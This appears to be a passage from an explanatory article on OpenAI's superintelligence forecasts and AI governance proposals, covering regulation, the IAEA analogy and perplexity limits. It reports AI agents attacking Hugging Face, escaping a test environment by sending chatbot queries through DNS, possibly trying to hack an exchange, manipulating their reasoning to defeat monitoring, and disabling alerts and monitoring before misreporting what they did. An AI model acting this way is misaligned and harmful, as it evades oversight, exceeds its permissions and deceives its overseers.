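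OpenAI may already have softened the wording of its next goal, set for March 2028. After the livestream, The Decoder described the goal as a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own research projects. In September 2026 OpenAI described one that "can work under human supervision". It may have added the supervision for safety, since it admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely and says it will slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI could therefore miss the 2028 goal because of safety concerns rather than a lack of capability. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought RSI looked like OpenAI's "new AGI", and without a fixed definition it could become just as hard to tell whether OpenAI has achieved it.

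### Superalignment and Sutskever's departure

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got that share.

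In November 2023 Sutskever took part in the board's brief removal of Altman as chief executive. He left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned at the same time. OpenAI then dissolved the team, about ten months into its planned four years, and moved its remaining members to other groups.

The four-year deadline, July 2027, hasn't passed, but OpenAI is unlikely to meet it. The team had planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to make superintelligence safe. OpenAI now says the automated AI researcher it expects to have by March 2028 could do this job. That date is eight months after the company had hoped to have solved the problem, and about when Altman said the first superintelligence might appear.

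After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which aims to build superintelligence by a different technical route. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system that could learn as well as a human, and become superhuman as a result, was "5 to 20" years away, or between late 2030 and late 2045. If every year in that range is equally likely, there is about a one-in-six chance that such a system arrives before OpenAI's deadline of May 2033. Sutskever could therefore still call the 2023 forecast conceivable, but his estimate is far more cautious than Altman's "almost certain", which came two weeks after the forecast.

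The two men disagree mainly about method. Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling", when companies made progress mostly by using more data and computing power. He thinks the field now needs new ideas about how models learn. He later clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025). He also told Patel that companies whose approach stalled could still earn "stupendous" revenue. If he is right about both, AI might meet the weak reading of the output claim years before it meets the strong reading of the skill claim. He said this before AI's run of mathematical results in 2026, which came from companies that had kept scaling.

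### Do the forecasts serve fundraising?

Critics have often noted that OpenAI publishes forecasts when it needs money. TechSpot pointed out that Altman published *The Intelligence Age* while the company was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. Shah (2025) reported in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* that OpenAI announced its 2025 research goals as it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* that the company was also planning huge spending. Investors are more likely to fund this spending if they believe superintelligence is near.

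Sutskever has a financial interest too, but a different one, because SSI's case to investors is stronger if the big labs' methods are missing something. The company had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

OpenAI's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check its forecasts against results, and some of them had dates. In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". He was right: an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and outsiders could check the proof. By its own account, OpenAI also met its target date for the research intern. Altman's forecast that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world isn't due yet, and it is too vague to fail because robots already do some of those tasks.

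These successes count in OpenAI's favour, but they are weak evidence that its forecast for 2033 is right. Both came within a year of the forecast, and OpenAI's leaders can see models and research plans that outsiders can't, which makes the next year much easier for them to predict than the next ten. Most of their longer forecasts haven't reached their deadlines yet, and of these, the four-year plan for Superalignment has gone worst.

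## What has become of the proposal for an IAEA-like body?

No worldwide body holds any of the powers that OpenAI proposed in 2023. Companies have made voluntary commitments, and the EU and two US states have passed binding laws. Altman still favours something like the IAEA, but OpenAI's latest policy proposals would give nobody the power to stop a company from building or releasing a model.

### The 2023 plan

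The authority that OpenAI proposed would oversee projects above a threshold of capability or compute (the computing power used to train or run a model). It would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely they deployed a model and set requirements for keeping it secure. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies and open-source developers working below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

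Altman, Brockman and Sutskever expected the international agency to come last. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the rules it might one day impose, and individual countries would then put those rules into law. The agency would also back any agreement among the leading developers to limit yearly growth in AI capability.

### Voluntary commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, promised at the White House to let outside experts test their models before release and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

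President Trump and AI companies signed further voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

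龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to start around the end of the year. It would support independent evaluators working inside each company and set rules for reporting safety incidents. The companies still disagree about whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to others, as 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) also reports. Without its own testers, the authority would find it harder to challenge a company's results.

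OpenAI has twice stopped some of its training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 20 September, another agent got out of its test environment. It had no permission to use the internet, but it found it could send queries to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its own defences.

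These pauses were expensive and no law required them, but OpenAI alone decided what to disclose and when it was safe to restart. Transluce, an independent research group, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend as the September escape. Kahn asked OpenAI about this and got no reply, whereas an inspector with a right of access could have checked the claim.

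### Binding laws

The EU's AI Act is the closest any law has come to the 2023 plan. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to such models for evaluation, restrict them or order them off the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

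But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The models involved in OpenAI's escapes were unreleased, and OpenAI was training or testing them at the time. The authority that Altman and his co-authors described would have covered any "effort" above the threshold, including work on unreleased models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the largest must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

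The United States has no federal licence for frontier AI. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. 龙 reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia oppose this kind of regulation, arguing that it would overburden newer developers.

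### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel reviews evidence and governments discuss it at the dialogue, but neither body can inspect companies.

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Altman told the Council that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. He asked for rapid reporting of incidents and for common standards for testing and human oversight that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance.

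The European Commission is the only supranational body with powers like those OpenAI described, and it has them only within the EU.

| Power proposed in 2023 | Worldwide body with this power | Nearest equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect systems | None | The European Commission can demand access to models on the EU market |
| Require audits | None | Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors |
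| Test against safety standards | None | British and American government institutes test models by agreement with developers |
| Restrict deployment | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| Set security levels | None | The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the largest models |
| Track compute and energy | None | Developers must tell the Commission when training passes 10²⁵ operations |
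| Limit yearly growth in capability | None | None; some companies have slowed their own training |

### OpenAI's changing position

Altman asked for more regulation in 2023 than OpenAI does now. At his Senate hearing that May, he proposed a federal agency that would license AI projects above a certain scale and could revoke those licences. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, arguing that such rules should be federal. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman in May 2025 about a European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous" for America's race with China.

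These positions are partly compatible, because the 2023 post exempted less capable systems from licensing. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) made a similar distinction. For AI about as capable as the systems of the time, it recommended minimal new regulation and no "50-state patchwork" of laws. For superintelligence, it said companies would probably need to work closely with government agencies in several countries, and it doubted that typical regulation could do much.

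In his February 2026 speech in New Delhi, Altman said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI. OpenAI called for global oversight again in June. On 6 September, its chief scientist argued in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the labs' own safety commitments should become widely mandated conditions for continued development. He suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

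Two weeks later OpenAI asked the United States to lead an international effort on standards for frontier AI, including systems that help build their successors. The standards would cover how to measure automated research, when a person must review it, and how to report incidents. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. This proposal was about the most capable systems, so OpenAI's earlier exemption for weaker ones can't explain why it left out licences.

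Altman was apparently more ambitious in private. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October he told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. According to the article, he leaned towards the first, an IAEA-like body that would enforce safety standards. The second was to merge the main labs or pool their work. In the third, which he rejected, one company would get far enough ahead to deprive all its rivals of computing power. He said OpenAI needed to decide within a year which proposal to push for, but could not let competitors gain on it in the meantime.

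A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. But if every lab takes that position, none will slow down for long until someone can enforce the rule.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

A limit on yearly growth needs a unit, which the 2023 post didn't supply. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on 22 November: perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its log-perplexity *L* on a text of *N* tokens is

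*L* = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the last is that of token *N*. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 37% every time, and a score of 0.70 to giving it 50%.

OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal source code, which the models have not seen in training, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If labs agreed to lower the score by no more than 0.03 a year, for example,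 going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take at least two years.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone. Labs keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and perplexity reflects those gains.

Perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki himself notes that such reasoning doesn't improve a model's perplexity, although it can make the model far more capable. Two models with the same score could therefore pose very different risks. Labs also split text into tokens differently, so they would have to convert their scores to a common unit, such as loss per character. And a lab could lower its score by training on text similar to the test. To prevent this, an independent inspector would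 have to keep the test text secret and run every lab's models on it.

### The statement of 30 November 2026

Eight days later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its proposals overlap with those the two men made with Sutskever in 2023, but include less about enforcement. The comparison below draws on Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

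| Point | May 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | Possibly the yearly growth of frontier capability | How far superintelligence exceeds people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve |
| Measure | Capability, or resources such as compute | Perplexity |
| First limit | No figure | No figure, but it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do |
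| Condition for going further | Compliance with safety standards | Evidence of enough safeguards at each threshold |
| Who checks | An international authority | Not named |
| If a lab breaks the rules | The authority can restrict deployment | Not stated |
| Public's role | People worldwide decide democratically on the bounds for AI | Society decides how far AI should exceed human intelligence |

The newer statement is more useful on measurement and takes a firmer position on whether to build superintelligence at all. "Governance of superintelligence" argued in 2023 that trying to stop it would be risky and might require global surveillance. Altman and Brockman now write that they would rather never build it than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should make the same commitment. Without anyone to check compliance or impose a penalty, however, a lab that crossed a limit would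 face only criticism.

Monitoring is a sensible basis for the first limit, and OpenAI may already be close to that limit. OpenAI mainly monitors models by reading their written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that in October two OpenAI models helping to repair systems wrongly turned off security alerts and monitoring, then gave inaccurate accounts of what they had done. OpenAI would have to say how much monitoring is enough before anyone could tell whether its models had passed the limit.

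On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The 14-day wait is short, but outsiders can understand it more easily than a limit with no number.

### How well the nuclear comparison works

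The IAEA dates from 1957, as International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* noted in 2023. Its broad inspection powers came later, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries that join the treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors then weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. For each site and period they calculate

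material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 108 kg, leaving 2 kg unaccounted for. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, so inspectors would want to know whether the gap was a measurement error or theft.

This accounting works because nobody can copy plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive. A thief who copied it would leave the original in place, so the accounts would still balance.

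The IAEA also has less power than OpenAI's proposal implies. National regulators, not the agency, license reactors and can shut them down. If a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board reports it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

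Those five permanent members are also the treaty's recognised nuclear-weapon states, which accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. They include the United States and China, where most of the leading AI labs are. An AI agency with the same exemptions could inspect those labs only if the two governments offered them for inspection.

Supporters of the comparison can reply that inspectors would count chips instead of software. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, draws 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. Such a cluster is hard to hide, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. OpenAI's suggestion to track compute and energy was therefore one of the more practical parts of its plan.

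Better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the requirement had halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). At the eight-month rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, well below California's threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to inspect many more developers. It would be better to find large projects by tracking chips and electricity use, then test the models to decide which rules apply.

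Such inspections would need US consent, and the US government has opposed them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump's tone softened somewhat in early November 2026, when he said he didn't mind "guardrails" if they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).
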